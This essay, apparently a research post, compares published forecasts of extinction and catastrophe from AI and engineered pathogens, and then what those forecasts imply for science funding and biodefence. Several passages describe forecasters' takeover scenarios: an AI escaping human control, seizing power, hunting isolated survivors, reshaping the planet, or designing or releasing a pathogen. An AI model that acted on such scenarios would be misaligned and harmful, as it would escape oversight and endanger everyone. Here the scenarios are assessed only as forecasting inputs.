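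If Covid-19 came from a laboratory, people have already caused an epidemic that killed millions, and a base rate of zero is wrong. In 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on which genetic experiments to avoid. One such epidemic in the 50 years since would be a rate of 2% a year. Someone who thinks a laboratory origin is 20% likely could count Covid-19 as a fifth of an event, which gives 0.4% a year. Pinker's estimate of 60% gives 1.2%.

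These rates are very rough, because they come from one event and an arbitrary starting date. But the 0.4% is slightly above the 0.3% that experts surveyed in 2025 gave for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. So even someone who thinks Covid-19 probably came from animals has no reason to regard 0.3% as exaggerated.

A laboratory leak wouldn't vindicate Lugar's respondents, who were forecasting terrorism. It also wouldn't show that the virus was engineered.

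### Why these results don't test forecasts of catastrophe

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, while people who confidently expected a major biological attack have been wrong so far. The Active Site trial fits the same pattern, because forecasters expected far more novices to succeed with AI's help than did. This evidence supports raising the AI figures for 2100 and lowering the pathogen figures, but not by much.

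The resolved AI questions were about capability, not harm. For AI to cause a catastrophe, a system also has to escape human control or someone has to misuse it, and everyone else has to fail to stop the damage. A gold medal in mathematics is no direct evidence about any of this, though it weakens the argument that the probability is low because AI won't become powerful enough to be dangerous this century. But superforecasters and AI experts disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive than about what it would do, which none of the resolved questions tested.

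Faster AI progress doesn't clearly raise the AI-to-pathogen ratio either. If AI helps skilled people design worse pathogens, it increases both risks.

The biological forecasts are hard to judge for a different reason, since rare events usually don't happen even when the forecast was sound. Suppose one person gives an attack a 50% chance over five years and another gives it 5%. If no attack happens, the first had given that outcome a 50% chance and the second 95%, so the result favours the second forecast by less than 2 to 1. With forecasts of 20% and 2%, the result favours the lower one by only about 1.2 to 1.

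Survival provides almost no evidence about which extinction forecasts were better. The XPT's biorisk experts in effect put the chance of avoiding extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 99%, and superforecasters put it at 99.99%. If humanity survives to 2100, almost eight decades after the forecasts were made, that will favour the superforecasters' estimate by only about 1.01 to 1.

The failed forecasts were also about what terrorists would do between 2005 and 2015. The highest estimates for this century depend on technology that didn't exist then, so the failure of those forecasts is weak evidence against them. It does fit Pinker's argument that few people want mass destruction and even fewer can cause it, and it is probably a reason to slightly lower specialists' forecasts of attacks in the next few years.

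The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and will give more evidence about which forecasters to trust on AI than on biology. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. On public health, both groups expected about two international emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, so the result won't show which group to trust.

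## The figures on one scale

Five sets of forecasters have given probabilities for both AI and engineered pathogens for the same threshold and period. They are the Oxford respondents, Toby Ord, the XPT's superforecasters, the XPT's domain experts, and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site with matched questions about the two hazards. The crowd has two pairs of rows in this table because the 2023 figures, from Tamay's *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, combine people's answers differently from the latest ones.

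| Source | Threshold | Period | Engineered pathogen | AI | AI-to-pathogen ratio | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford survey | 1 billion dead | 2008–2100 | 10% | 5% | 0.5 | Opinion of conference participants |
| Oxford survey | Extinction | 2008–2100 | 2% | 5% | 2.5 | Same |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 2020–2120 | 3.3% | 10% | 3 | One author's judgement |
| XPT superforecasters | Catastrophe | 2022–2100 | 0.8% | 2.13% | 2.7 | Opinion, during a four-month tournament |
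| XPT superforecasters | Extinction | 2022–2100 | 0.01% | 0.38% | 38 | Same |
| XPT domain experts | Catastrophe | 2022–2100 | 3% | 12% | 4 | Opinion, a different panel for each hazard |
| XPT domain experts | Extinction | 2022–2100 | 1% | 3% | 3 | Same |
| Metaculus, 2023 | Catastrophe | To 2100 | 1.52% | 6.16% | 4.1 | Opinion, weighted by track record |
| Metaculus, 2023 | 95% dead | To 2100 | 0.07% | 3.39% | 48 | Same |
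| Metaculus, 2025–26 | Catastrophe | To 2100 | 8.1% | 8.8% | 1.1 | Opinion of the site's users |
| Metaculus, 2025–26 | 95% dead | To 2100 | 0.56% | 2.6% | 4.7 | Same |

Every row is mainly opinion, so these ratios avoid the flaw in dividing Carlsmith's judgement about AI by an extrapolation from past attacks.

The published probabilities are higher for AI than for engineered pandemics wherever the event is extinction, near-extinction or existential catastrophe, but the forecasters' estimates of the pathogen risk differ by a factor of about 300. Williams found the same ranking among XPT experts from other fields, so it doesn't come only from comparing worried AI specialists with calmer biologists. The agreement is still weaker evidence than five independent estimates would be, because the later forecasters could have read the earlier figures.

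The ratio of the AI figure to the pathogen figure ranges from 2.5 to 48, and most of that variation comes from the pathogen figures. At the highest thresholds, the AI figures run from 0.38% to 10%, a 26-fold range, and the pathogen figures from 0.01% to 3.3%, a 330-fold range. The two ratios above 30 are in the only two rows with a pathogen figure below 0.1%. One of these is the XPT superforecasters' ratio of 38. Their AI figure is the lowest for an event of this severity, so their ratio is high because they think a pathogen is extremely unlikely to kill everyone.

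At lower thresholds, even the order of the two risks changes. The Oxford respondents thought a pathogen was more likely than AI to kill a billion people, and the latest Metaculus figures for a catastrophe are close to equal for the two.

Two estimates from earlier sections don't fit the table. Pamlin and Armstrong's 0–10% for AI gives no single ratio, and James Fodor's two figures describe different outcomes. Hadshar also lists Fodor's AI estimate as 0.0005%, but Fodor's steps multiply to the fraction 0.0005, which is 0.05%. Aird's database lists Pamlin and Armstrong's synthetic biology figure as 0.0001%, which should be 0.01%. Both errors understate the original figure by a factor of 100. The first would reduce Fodor's ratio from 250 to 2.5, making it appear to agree exactly with Oxford's.

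### How Metaculus divides the question

The Metaculus series begins with a question about disasters of any kind. In *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, Tamay (2018) asked for the chance of such a fall within any five-year period. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) then asks whether, if a catastrophe happens, a particular hazard will have caused it, such as "biotechnology or bioengineered organisms" or an AI "failure-mode". Further questions ask whether, if that hazard does cause a catastrophe, the population will fall by 95% or more. Tamay allowed 25 years for this larger fall, so deaths from a slow collapse can count.

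Multiplying the three answers gives the chance of near-extinction from each hazard. The first line is for AI and the second for biotechnology:

35% × 25% × 30% = 2.6%

35% × 23% × 7% = 0.56%

The 35% dates from August 2025, the other two AI answers from June 2026, and the two biotechnology answers from July 2025. Each is the most recent value available, and the 23% had barely changed by October 2025. The ratio depends only on the later questions, because the 35% is the same in both lines and cancels out.

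The results have changed a good deal over the years:

| Date | AI, catastrophe | Biotechnology, catastrophe | Ratio | AI, 95% dead | Biotechnology, 95% dead | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 2021 | 3.99% | Probably above AI | Below 1 | 1.9% | 0.17% | 11 |
| June 2022 | 3.06% | 2.21% | 1.4 | 1.56% | 0.07% | 22 |
| September 2023 | 6.16% | 1.52% | 4.1 | 3.39% | 0.07% | 48 |
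| 2025–26 | 8.8% | 8.1% | 1.1 | 2.6% | 0.56% | 4.7 |

The 2021 biotechnology entry is an inference. Tamay's commentary lists nuclear war and bioengineered pathogens as the most likely causes of a catastrophe. This ranking doesn't match the 2022 or 2023 numbers and seems to be left over from the first version.

The fall in the last row is not evidence that opinion has shifted towards pathogens, because the earlier and later figures come from different kinds of forecast. Up to 2023, Tamay used a forecast that gives more weight to users with good track records and corrects for their past over- or underconfidence. The 2025–26 figures are the crowd forecasts that any visitor can see, which can differ a lot from the weighted ones. One early commenter noticed that the visible forecast for a catastrophe of any kind was 24%, while the weighted forecasts for the separate causes added up to about 14%.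 A Metaculus representative replied that the weighted forecast for the total was also lower than the visible one.

The ratio also compares forecasts from different groups of users. By the latest counts, 468 users had answered the question about AI as the cause, and about half as many had answered the one about biotechnology. Commenters under Tamay's post warned that forecasts on related questions can contradict each other because different people answer them.

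Metaculus forecasters disagree much more about AI than about biology. In October 2024, the middle half of forecasts for the chance that AI would be the cause, if a catastrophe occurred, ran from 10% to 67%. The same range for biotechnology was 15–35% in July 2025. The difference is even larger on the severity questions, which Metaculus added to its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) three months after the first ones. The middle half of forecasts for the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of people ran from 13% to 86% in December 2024, compared with 4% to 15% for a biological catastrophe in January 2025.

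The median of such a divided group can shift easily. The median answer on AI severity was 45% in December 2024, 22% in August 2025 and 30% in June 2026. Using 45% instead of 30% would make the ratio 7.0, and using 22% would make it 3.4.

None of these questions uses the XPT's definition of extinction, but lbiii (2024), another Metaculus user, asked for the chance that AI reduces humanity below 5,000 people before 2100. The crowd's answer was 2%, between the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Metaculus doesn't seem to have a matching question for pathogens, but its forecasters gave a 22% chance that humanity would die out within 20 years of falling below 400 million people, a loss of about 95%. Multiplying 0.56% by 22% gives a crude estimate of about 0.12% for extinction from biotechnology, so the AI figure is roughly 16 times as high.

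The same method gives 0.6% for AI, well below the 2% that respondents gave when asked directly. Either they think survivors of an AI catastrophe would have much worse prospects than survivors of catastrophes in general, or different people answered the two questions (only 44 answered the one about recovery).

Metaculus forecasters also expect an AI catastrophe to come sooner than a biological one, if either happens this century. The median date is June 2036 in *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019) and March 2052 in *If there is a biotechnological or bioengineered organism catastrophe this century* (2019), though only 38 people contributed to the biological date. Forecasters put three-quarters of the AI risk before 2051 but slightly less than half of the biological risk, so the ratio of AI risk to biological risk would be about one and a half times as high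 for the next 25 years as for the whole century. By contrast, XPT superforecasters in 2022 put only a third of their AI catastrophe risk before 2050.

### Why nobody can win by forecasting extinction

Metaculus awards points for accuracy, but people who correctly forecast extinction will not be there to receive them. Under a squared-error penalty, someone who believes the chance of extinction is *q* and writes *p* pays *p*² if humanity survives. If humanity doesn't survive, they pay nothing, because no one is left to collect. The expected penalty is

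(1 − *q*)*p*²

which is smallest at *p* = 0, however high *q* is. Anyone who cared only about their score would enter the lowest number the site accepts.

A Metaculus user once recommended, half as a joke, cheating for points in this way, and one commenter under Tamay's post worried that some forecasters take the idea seriously. Another commenter gave Metaculus a 6% chance of existing in 2100 and a present-day user a 1% chance of being alive then, and guessed that such a user would have a 15% chance of still caring. Together these make about 1 in 10,000, which is a good reason to doubt that many people cheat for points. But the reward for an honest and careful forecast is just as unlikely, so the accuracy of the forecasts depends on forecasters wanting to be right for its own sake.

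The problem is milder for disasters that leave survivors, though it doesn't vanish. Consider the question of whether an AI catastrophe will kill 95% of people. A forecaster has a 5% chance of surviving if the answer is yes and, let's say, a 90% chance if it is no. Someone who believes the probability is 30%, and who cares only about their score in futures where they are alive, should write

(0.3 × 0.05) ÷ (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 2%

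The crowd's actual answer was 30%. Unless the typical forecaster secretly believes something close to 90%, most of them aren't playing this game.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* notes that the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to settle, and by then it could be too late to act on the answers. It recommends using a portfolio of questions that make up for one another's weaknesses.

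### Newer figures for AI

The research group AI Impacts has several times asked people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences much the same question about extreme outcomes. It asks them to suppose that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity. Aird records a median of 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. extinction)" in the first round, published in 2017. The median was also 5% in the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts does not appear to have published a later round.

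This 5% doesn't belong in the same column as the figures for 2100. It is conditional on such machines arriving and has no end date, and "extremely bad" may include outcomes in which people survive. Because respondents don't have to estimate when the technology will arrive, faster progress doesn't necessarily change their answer, which may be why the median has stayed the same. Wording also matters, since a 2022 question about people losing control of advanced AI drew a higher median, 10%, even though losing control is only one of the ways things could go extremely badly.

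AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023, 95% of respondents answered one of the two types of question that mentioned extinction and 97% answered the other, contrary to the suspicion that only a handful did. Blank answers are therefore much less of a worry here than in the Oxford survey. People who ignored the invitation could still have differed from those who accepted, as the researchers who ran the first round acknowledged.

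In the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harmful AI-driven event by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. In the XPT, superforecasters were less worried than experts on every AI question about mass death. Here they were slightly more worried, perhaps because the question is about a much smaller disaster. Most of them expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and fewer expected people to use AI deliberately as a weapon.

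The panel also estimated the probability of a global catastrophe related to AI, which it put about five times as high if AI progresses rapidly as if it progresses slowly. Some of the difference between the AI figures in the main table could therefore come from different expectations about speed, which the sources mostly don't separate out.

Biology has no comparable series. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed its 46 experts in a single round, and the closest thing to a repeat is the later panel that Active Site's trial prompted. The only published extinction figure from a panel of biorisk specialists is still the one that seven people gave in 2022.

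Some standing questions let the public follow opinion from month to month. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025) has been open since February 2025 and covers outbreaks in animals and crops as well as people. In Metaculus' *Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?* (2019), 160 forecasters put the chance at 25%. Another 54 forecasters gave a 3% chance that an engineered pandemic will have infected a billion people within five years of the arrival of AGI. But general crowds answer these questions, and the events are far smaller than a catastrophe, except for the billion infections, which need not kill many people.

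A current ratio is hard to calculate because AI figures are available from 2026, while the comparable pathogen figures are mostly from 2022 or earlier. If specialists in both fields have become more worried since then, updating only the AI figures would exaggerate how far they exceed the pathogen figures.

### Why AI's lead grows with the death toll

The ratio of AI risk to engineered-pandemic risk at a higher threshold equals the ratio at a lower threshold multiplied by a second factor. That factor is how many times as likely an AI disaster is as a pathogen disaster to reach the higher threshold once it has reached the lower one. The lower threshold is a billion deaths in the Oxford figures and a catastrophe in the others.

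| Forecasters | Ratio at lower threshold | AI disaster gets that much worse | Pathogen disaster gets that much worse | Ratio at higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford survey | 0.5 | 100% | 20% | 2.5 |
| XPT superforecasters | 2.7 | 18% | 1.25% | 38 |
| XPT domain experts | 4 | 25% | 33% | 3 |
| Metaculus, 2023 | 4.1 | 55% | 4.6% | 48 |
| Metaculus, 2025–26 | 1.1 | 30% | 7% | 4.7 |

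The ratio grows with severity in every row except the XPT domain experts' row, which is the only one that combines two separate panels.

A simple explanation for the pattern is that a pathogen has to reach its victims, and contact between people falls as they die, flee or shut themselves in. The last survivors would be those hardest to reach from the start. An AI system trying to kill everyone could search for them. Some XPT forecasters made the argument about pathogens in detail. Hadshar quotes one team on the two million people in the Sahara and the roughly ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. Another forecaster thought humanity would survive the worst possible biological weapon if a single tribe fully isolated itself.

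The margin is thinner than this suggests. If half the uncontacted people died along with everyone else, the number of survivors would be about at the XPT's cut-off for extinction. Most people in remote places have some contact with others, including those in the Sahara, who trade. Islands could close their borders only if they had enough warning. A group trying to kill everyone would also know that isolated people were the obstacle, and might try more than once.

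The AI half of the explanation also has problems. Several XPT teams doubted that an AI system would pursue people who posed no threat to it. One team compared such people to raccoons, which humans have no reason to exterminate. Another thought that even a system trying to turn the world into paperclips would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for raw material. If these teams are right, isolation protects people from AI about as well as from disease.

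Other forecasters replied that a system wouldn't need to hunt anyone, because it could change the planet in ways that nobody escapes. It could, for instance, remove oxygen from the air to stop metal from rusting, or cool the climate for its computers. This supports the high AI figures better than the pursuit argument does, because the system needs no interest in the survivors. But it does need power over the whole planet, which most AI disasters need not involve. If a catastrophe came from the failures of infrastructure and the military systems that the Forecasting Research Institute's recent panel expected, no opponent would be left to kill the survivors. It would be more like a nuclear war. XPT superforecasters thought that a nuclear war that had killed a tenth of humanity had less than a 2% chance of ending in extinction.

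The pattern may also reflect which events respondents imagine. People who take an AI catastrophe seriously tend to picture a hostile superintelligence, and they treat near-extinction as almost part of the definition. Those who picture an accident give near-extinction a low probability. The middle half of Metaculus answers ran from 13% to 86%, which suggests two groups with different events in mind. The median describes neither group well, so the growth of the ratio with severity is more trustworthy than its exact size.

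### Pathogens that an AI designs or releases

If an AI system killed people with a pathogen, or a terrorist relied on an AI system to design one, the event would fit either column of the table. Estimators who sort these cases differently will get different ratios even if they agree about what is likely to happen.

Ord's main scenario for "unaligned" AI is a system that seizes control of the future, and a system that did so with a pathogen would presumably count there. The terrorist is harder to place, because later in the same chapter Ord mentions a gradual handover of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones as further threats. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* gives three possible readings of the 1 in 10. It could include all of these threats, it could include only some because Ord thinks the rest are negligible, or it could leave out substantial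 risks that he didn't estimate. In his 2024 talk, Ord discussed language models that help bioterrorists as part of the pandemic risk, which suggests that he sorts cases by whether a human or the AI is in control, though he hasn't stated such a rule.

Many forecasters in the XPT counted such pathogens under AI. One team's summary reports that many of its members cited a "super pathogen" that an AI might develop or release, by accident or on purpose. It is not known whether they also counted it under pathogens, because the organisers collected no reasons for those answers. Williams notes that the questions about biological attacks may have missed such deaths, because the organisers defined a non-state actor as an individual, group or organisation without official ties to a government, which may not cover an AI.

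The superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.01% from engineered pathogens and 0.38% from AI, so they can have double counted at most 0.01 percentage points. If the pathogen figure included all the risk of an AI using a pathogen to cause extinction, this route could make up at most a thirty-eighth of the AI figure. They therefore either thought the route nearly impossible or counted it only under AI.

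The superforecasters' totals don't show double counting either. Their median for extinction from any cause, which the organisers asked about separately, was 1%. Their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and non-human causes such as asteroids add up to 0.47%. For catastrophe, the medians for individual causes add up to 8.0%, and the total was 9.05%. If people had counted the same deaths twice on a large scale, the sums would probably have exceeded the totals, though medians don't have to add up and the list of causes was incomplete.

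An invented example shows how much the sorting can matter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2.5% chance that AI causes extinction without using a pathogen, a 2% chance that people cause it with a pathogen and no help from AI, and a 1.5% chance that an AI system causes it with a pathogen. At most one of the three can happen, so the total risk is 6%.

| Where the 1.5% goes | AI | Engineered pathogen | AI-to-pathogen ratio | Sum |
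| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI only | 4% | 2% | 2 | 6% |
| Pathogens only | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.71 | 6% |
| Both | 4% | 3.5% | 1.1 | 7.5% |

AI appears twice as dangerous as pathogens in the first row and less dangerous in the second, although the forecaster's views are the same in both. In the third row, AI again appears more dangerous, but the total is a quarter too high.

It is easy to work out how large the shared part must be to reverse a ranking. Call the ratio *r*, and suppose that the AI figure includes all the shared risk and the pathogen figure none of it. Moving a share *s* of the AI risk to the other column makes pathogens the greater danger when

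*s* > ½ × (1 − 1/*r*)

Ord's ratio is 3, and moving a third of his 10% for AI to engineered pandemics would make both probabilities 6.7%. The share that would make the two equal is 30% for the Oxford survey's extinction figures and only 4% for the latest Metaculus figures for a catastrophe. Even with the superforecasters' ratio of 38, moving 49% would reverse the order, and moving more than half always does, however large the ratio.

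Probably well under half of the AI extinction risk involves pathogens, since an AI system that used one would face the same scattered survivors as anyone else and would need another way to kill them. One XPT team was also sceptical that an AI system could easily create a new pathogen, arguing that this takes a lot of laboratory experiments as well as intelligence, and that the system might need help from the people it meant to kill. Pathogens could account for a much larger share of the risk at the catastrophe threshold, which doesn't require killing isolated survivors. The ranking of the two risks is already least secure at that threshold.

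The transfer can also go the other way. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel counted people's deliberate use of AI as a weapon among the harms driven by AI. By that rule, an epidemic that a terrorist could not have started without a chatbot would move from the pathogen column to the AI column, and AI's lead would grow. A survey could avoid this problem by asking about the three cases in the example separately.

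Even with perfect sorting, the two risks would not be independent. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) expected AI progress to make natural pandemics less likely and engineered ones more likely. Progress since then has made their headline forecast look far too low, but this part of their argument doesn't depend on that forecast. They also allowed a 10% chance that pandemics would delay transformative AGI beyond 2043. A severe enough pandemic could therefore lower the AI risk, at least for a while. An AI takeover in the 2030s would also leave fewer decades in which people could release a pathogen.

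Faster AI progress could also raise both figures. The institute's recent panel expected rapid progress to make an AI catastrophe five times as likely. If it had the same effect on the chance of a pathogen catastrophe, both probabilities would be five times as high and their ratio would stay the same.

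## What the figures imply for research policy and spending

Whether the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen is 0.01% or 1% affects some decisions but not others. Two people who worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, chose figures at opposite ends of that range. Matt Clancy, a research fellow, leans towards the XPT superforecasters' 0.01% and thinks society should keep trying to speed up science. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme, puts the risk at 1–3% and wants to stockpile masks.

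### From forecasts for 2100 to yearly risks

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether a philanthropist who makes science more productive does more good than harm. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also let small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. Clancy calls the period that begins when they can do this the time of perils. He compares the world as it is with one where science pauses for a year. The pause loses some of the benefits of science but delays the perils by a year.

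XPT forecasters estimated risks by 2030, 2050 and 2100, so Clancy had to infer the yearly risks. He first allowed for the chance that extinction from another cause, or an AI-driven economic transformation, would come before any engineered pandemic. He put this chance by 2100 at 3.65% based on superforecasters' other XPT answers and 30.1% based on domain experts'. Someone who expects AI to transform the world soon may give a low figure for pandemics by 2100 and still think each year before the transformation is dangerous. Clancy therefore raised both groups' pandemic forecasts to show the risk if neither event came first. The experts' 1% for extinction became 1.43%, while the superforecasters' 0.01% barely changed.

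He then assumed that the yearly risk jumps once, when the time of perils begins, and chose a date that fitted the forecasts. For superforecasters, he chose 2038, with the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity rising from 0.04% to 0.08%. For experts, he chose 2037, with the chance rising from 0.18% to 0.58%. He also assumed that pandemics that kill 1–10% of humanity kill 2% on average, and that larger ones short of extinction kill 20%. From these figures he calculated the extra chance that an average person dies in any one year.

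| During the time of perils | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra mortality per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% | 18 |
| Chance of extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.02286% | 143 |

The second gap is wider than the XPT's original hundredfold because Clancy adjusted the pathogen forecasts for AI, using the AI specialists' probability of an economic transformation as the experts' figure. Part of the 143-fold gap therefore comes from combining two panels. The first gap is also related to the second. More than half of the experts' extra mortality comes from the small chance that everybody dies, compared with about 8% for superforecasters. Both of the experts' figures therefore depend heavily on an extinction estimate from only seven people.

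### When faster science becomes a bad bet

Clancy introduces the model with a parent who cares equally about a child and a grandchild. A year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. It also brings the time of perils forward by a year, which adds a risk *d* of losing both lives. The parent should be indifferent when

2*d* = 0.125% + 0.261%

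so *d* is about 0.19%. The full model gives a break-even of 0.15% extra mortality a year, or 0.13% with more realistic assumptions about health. To reach 0.15%, engineered pandemics would have to kill half of humanity about once every 320 years.

Both groups' figures fall well below that. If a pandemic could kill many people but never end civilisation, faster science would be worth having whichever group was right. In the more realistic version, using the superforecasters' figure, a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. With the experts' figure, it does 48 times as much.

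Extinction changes the answer because it also destroys the value of everything that would have come later. The break-even value of the future is roughly the benefit of a year of science divided by the extra chance of extinction. Clancy's returns imply that the benefit equals 0.0303 years of the whole world's present welfare with the superforecasters' mortality figure, or about 11 days, and 0.0214 years with the experts', or about 8 days. The first line below uses the superforecasters' figures and the second the experts':

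0.0303 ÷ 0.0000016 ≈ 18,900 years

0.0214 ÷ 0.0002286 ≈ 94 years

By Clancy's exact formula, the risk from science outweighs its benefits if the long-run future is worth more than 18,967 years of present welfare on the superforecasters' estimates, or 95 years on the experts'. His simpler health model gives 90,964 and 472 years. If the experts are right, anyone who values the long-run future at more than a few centuries of present welfare should therefore want slower science. If the superforecasters are right, that conclusion requires valuing the future at tens of thousands of years.

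How much the future is worth depends mostly on the discount rate, the percentage by which each year counts for less than the one before. US government guidance suggested 1.1% for effects in the very long run. With Clancy's assumption of 1% income growth, that rate makes the future worth about 130 years of present welfare, which is above the experts' break-even in one health model and below it in the other. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used 1.6 million years in 2017, which would count against faster science even on the superforecasters' figures. Clancy similarly argues that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy could make the future valuable enough for the risks of faster science to outweigh its benefits.

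AI affects the calculation mainly through timing. Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 74 years to improve the average person's life, and that each year brings a 2% chance of a change so large that past trends stop being a guide. The chance of going 74 years without such a change is 22%. Someone who expects AI sooner might raise the annual chance to 5%, which cuts the 22% to 2% but still leaves a 46% chance of reaching the time of perils, which the model starts after 15 years. Expecting AI sooner therefore makes faster science look worse in this model, because it reduces the expected benefits more than the expected dangers.

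He leaves out the direct dangers of AI because he thinks large companies drive AI progress, outside the universities and public laboratories that his philanthropist could influence, whereas most fundamental advances in biology still come from academic research. If he is right, the answer stays the same even if AI is many times as dangerous as pathogens, because a grant to improve academic science would do little to change the AI risk.

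### Why Clancy leans towards the superforecasters

The first of Clancy's three reasons is that people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risks. The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. The corresponding figures for experts were 1.1% and 32%. He takes this as a sign that the less worried participants understood the opposing arguments better. But the scoring may favour low forecasts, which would explain part of the pattern.

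Clancy also suspects that the experts are pessimistic in general. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance of a catastrophe from causes such as asteroids, which have nothing to do with AI, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. He thinks pessimists are more likely to become experts in catastrophe, while superforecasters learn from their mistakes when they are too pessimistic or too optimistic. This is his best argument, and it supports lowering the experts' figures somewhat. However, an expert who worries too much about asteroids may still know more about viruses than a generalist does.

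The last reason is track record. In a 2014 study, specialists gave ranges for the chance that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The low ends of their ranges add up to 1.23 attacks, the midpoints to 2.75 and the high ends to 5.4. Clancy counts one actual attack. If attacks happen independently, exactly one is about twice as likely under the low total as under the middle one, which slightly favours the lower forecasts. More recent evidence doesn't strengthen that case, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well.

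Clancy gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right. If the experts are right instead, he sees even odds that the dangerous discoveries have already happened, in which case slowing science can't delay the perils. He also sees even odds that faster science would get humanity through the dangerous period sooner, as research money poured into AIDS and Covid-19 once they became crises. The chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk is then

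25% × 50% × 50% ≈ 6%

He admits that the losses in the 6% could still exceed the gains in the rest. Averaging the two groups' yearly extinction risks, with his three-quarters weight on the superforecasters, gives about 0.006%, or 36 times the superforecasters' figure. Applying both sets of even odds lowers the risk to about 0.0015% and the break-even value of the future to roughly 2,000 years of present welfare. This calculation leaves out the benefit of faster science in the cases where it shortens the danger. Still, a funder who thinks the superforecasters are probably right shouldn't simply use their figure, because nearly all the expected harm comes from the chance that they are wrong.

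Clancy declines to do this calculation, saying he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower biological risk as separate goals, with exceptions for unusually dangerous work such as gain-of-function research. This approach is sensible if a funder can reduce the risk directly, as Snyder-Beattie proposes to do.

### Snyder-Beattie's 1–3%

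In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at "something like 1% to 3%". The interviewer, Wiblin, describes this in a written summary as the risk of human extinction "in our lifetimes". The middle of the range, 2%, matches the Oxford survey's figure and is about a hundred times Snyder-Beattie's 2017 power-law result.

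He showed no calculation. He pointed to the Soviet weapons programme and the 40 years of technological progress since, and argued that a deadly disease needn't kill its hosts too quickly to keep spreading. HIV, for example, spread for decades before anyone noticed it. His worst case is mirror bacteria, which could persist in soil and infect animals and plants as well as people. The 2025 figure depends on the future technology that he and Millett left out in 2017, so the hundredfold rise doesn't come from new data on attacks.

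Mirror bacteria are also his clearest example of a risk that people have already reduced. He used to put the chance of extinction from them at 1–2%, and thinks it fell by a factor of two to four after scientists in the field turned against making them. That would have removed 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points of risk at very little cost.

Snyder-Beattie accepts that AI may be more dangerous. Even someone who gives AI a 30% chance of causing extinction, he argues, could reasonably work on pathogens, because the problem is easier to reduce and fewer than 100 people work full-time on the worst cases. The size of a risk and the value of extra effort are different quantities. What a funder gets for each dollar is

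risk × share of the risk removed ÷ cost

and a smaller risk can come out ahead if a project removes more of it or costs less.

### What the plan would have to achieve

Snyder-Beattie's plan in *The Four Pillars* (2025) starts from the fact that any pathogen has to enter a body to do harm. The first pillar is a stockpile of elastomeric respirators, reusable rubber masks that typically let through less than 1% of particles. If an infected person and a healthy one both wear masks that let through 1%, only 0.01% of the particles reach the healthy person. The second pillar is cheap ways to keep buildings free of germs, and the third is routine genetic sequencing to catch diseases that spread without symptoms. The first three pillars are meant to keep essential workers alive and the economy running until the fourth, drugs and vaccines, is ready.

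He thinks the first three could be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. About half of that would buy 30 million masks for American workers. A stockpile in one country could prevent extinction without preventing a catastrophe elsewhere, so the case for this version of the plan is stronger for extinction than for less severe catastrophes.

Wiblin introduced the plan as one that Snyder-Beattie's team thinks could cut the worst biological risks "by at least half". Halving a 2% risk removes one percentage point, as much as cutting a 10% AI risk by a tenth. The comparison looks quite different with other published figures:

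| Figures used | Pathogen risk | AI risk | Percentage points removed by halving the pathogen risk | Cut in AI risk that removes as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snyder-Beattie's midpoint, with 10% for AI | 2% | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Snyder-Beattie's midpoint, with 30% for AI | 2% | 30% | 1 | 3.3% |
| Ord | 3.3% | 10% | 1.7 | 17% |
| XPT domain experts | 1% | 3% | 0.5 | 17% |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.38% | 0.005 | 1.3% |

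The last column is one half divided by the AI-to-pathogen ratio. With Ord's ratio of 3, an AI project would have to remove a sixth of the AI risk to match the plan, which would be hard to do with $1 billion. With the superforecasters' ratio of 38, it would have to remove about an eightieth.

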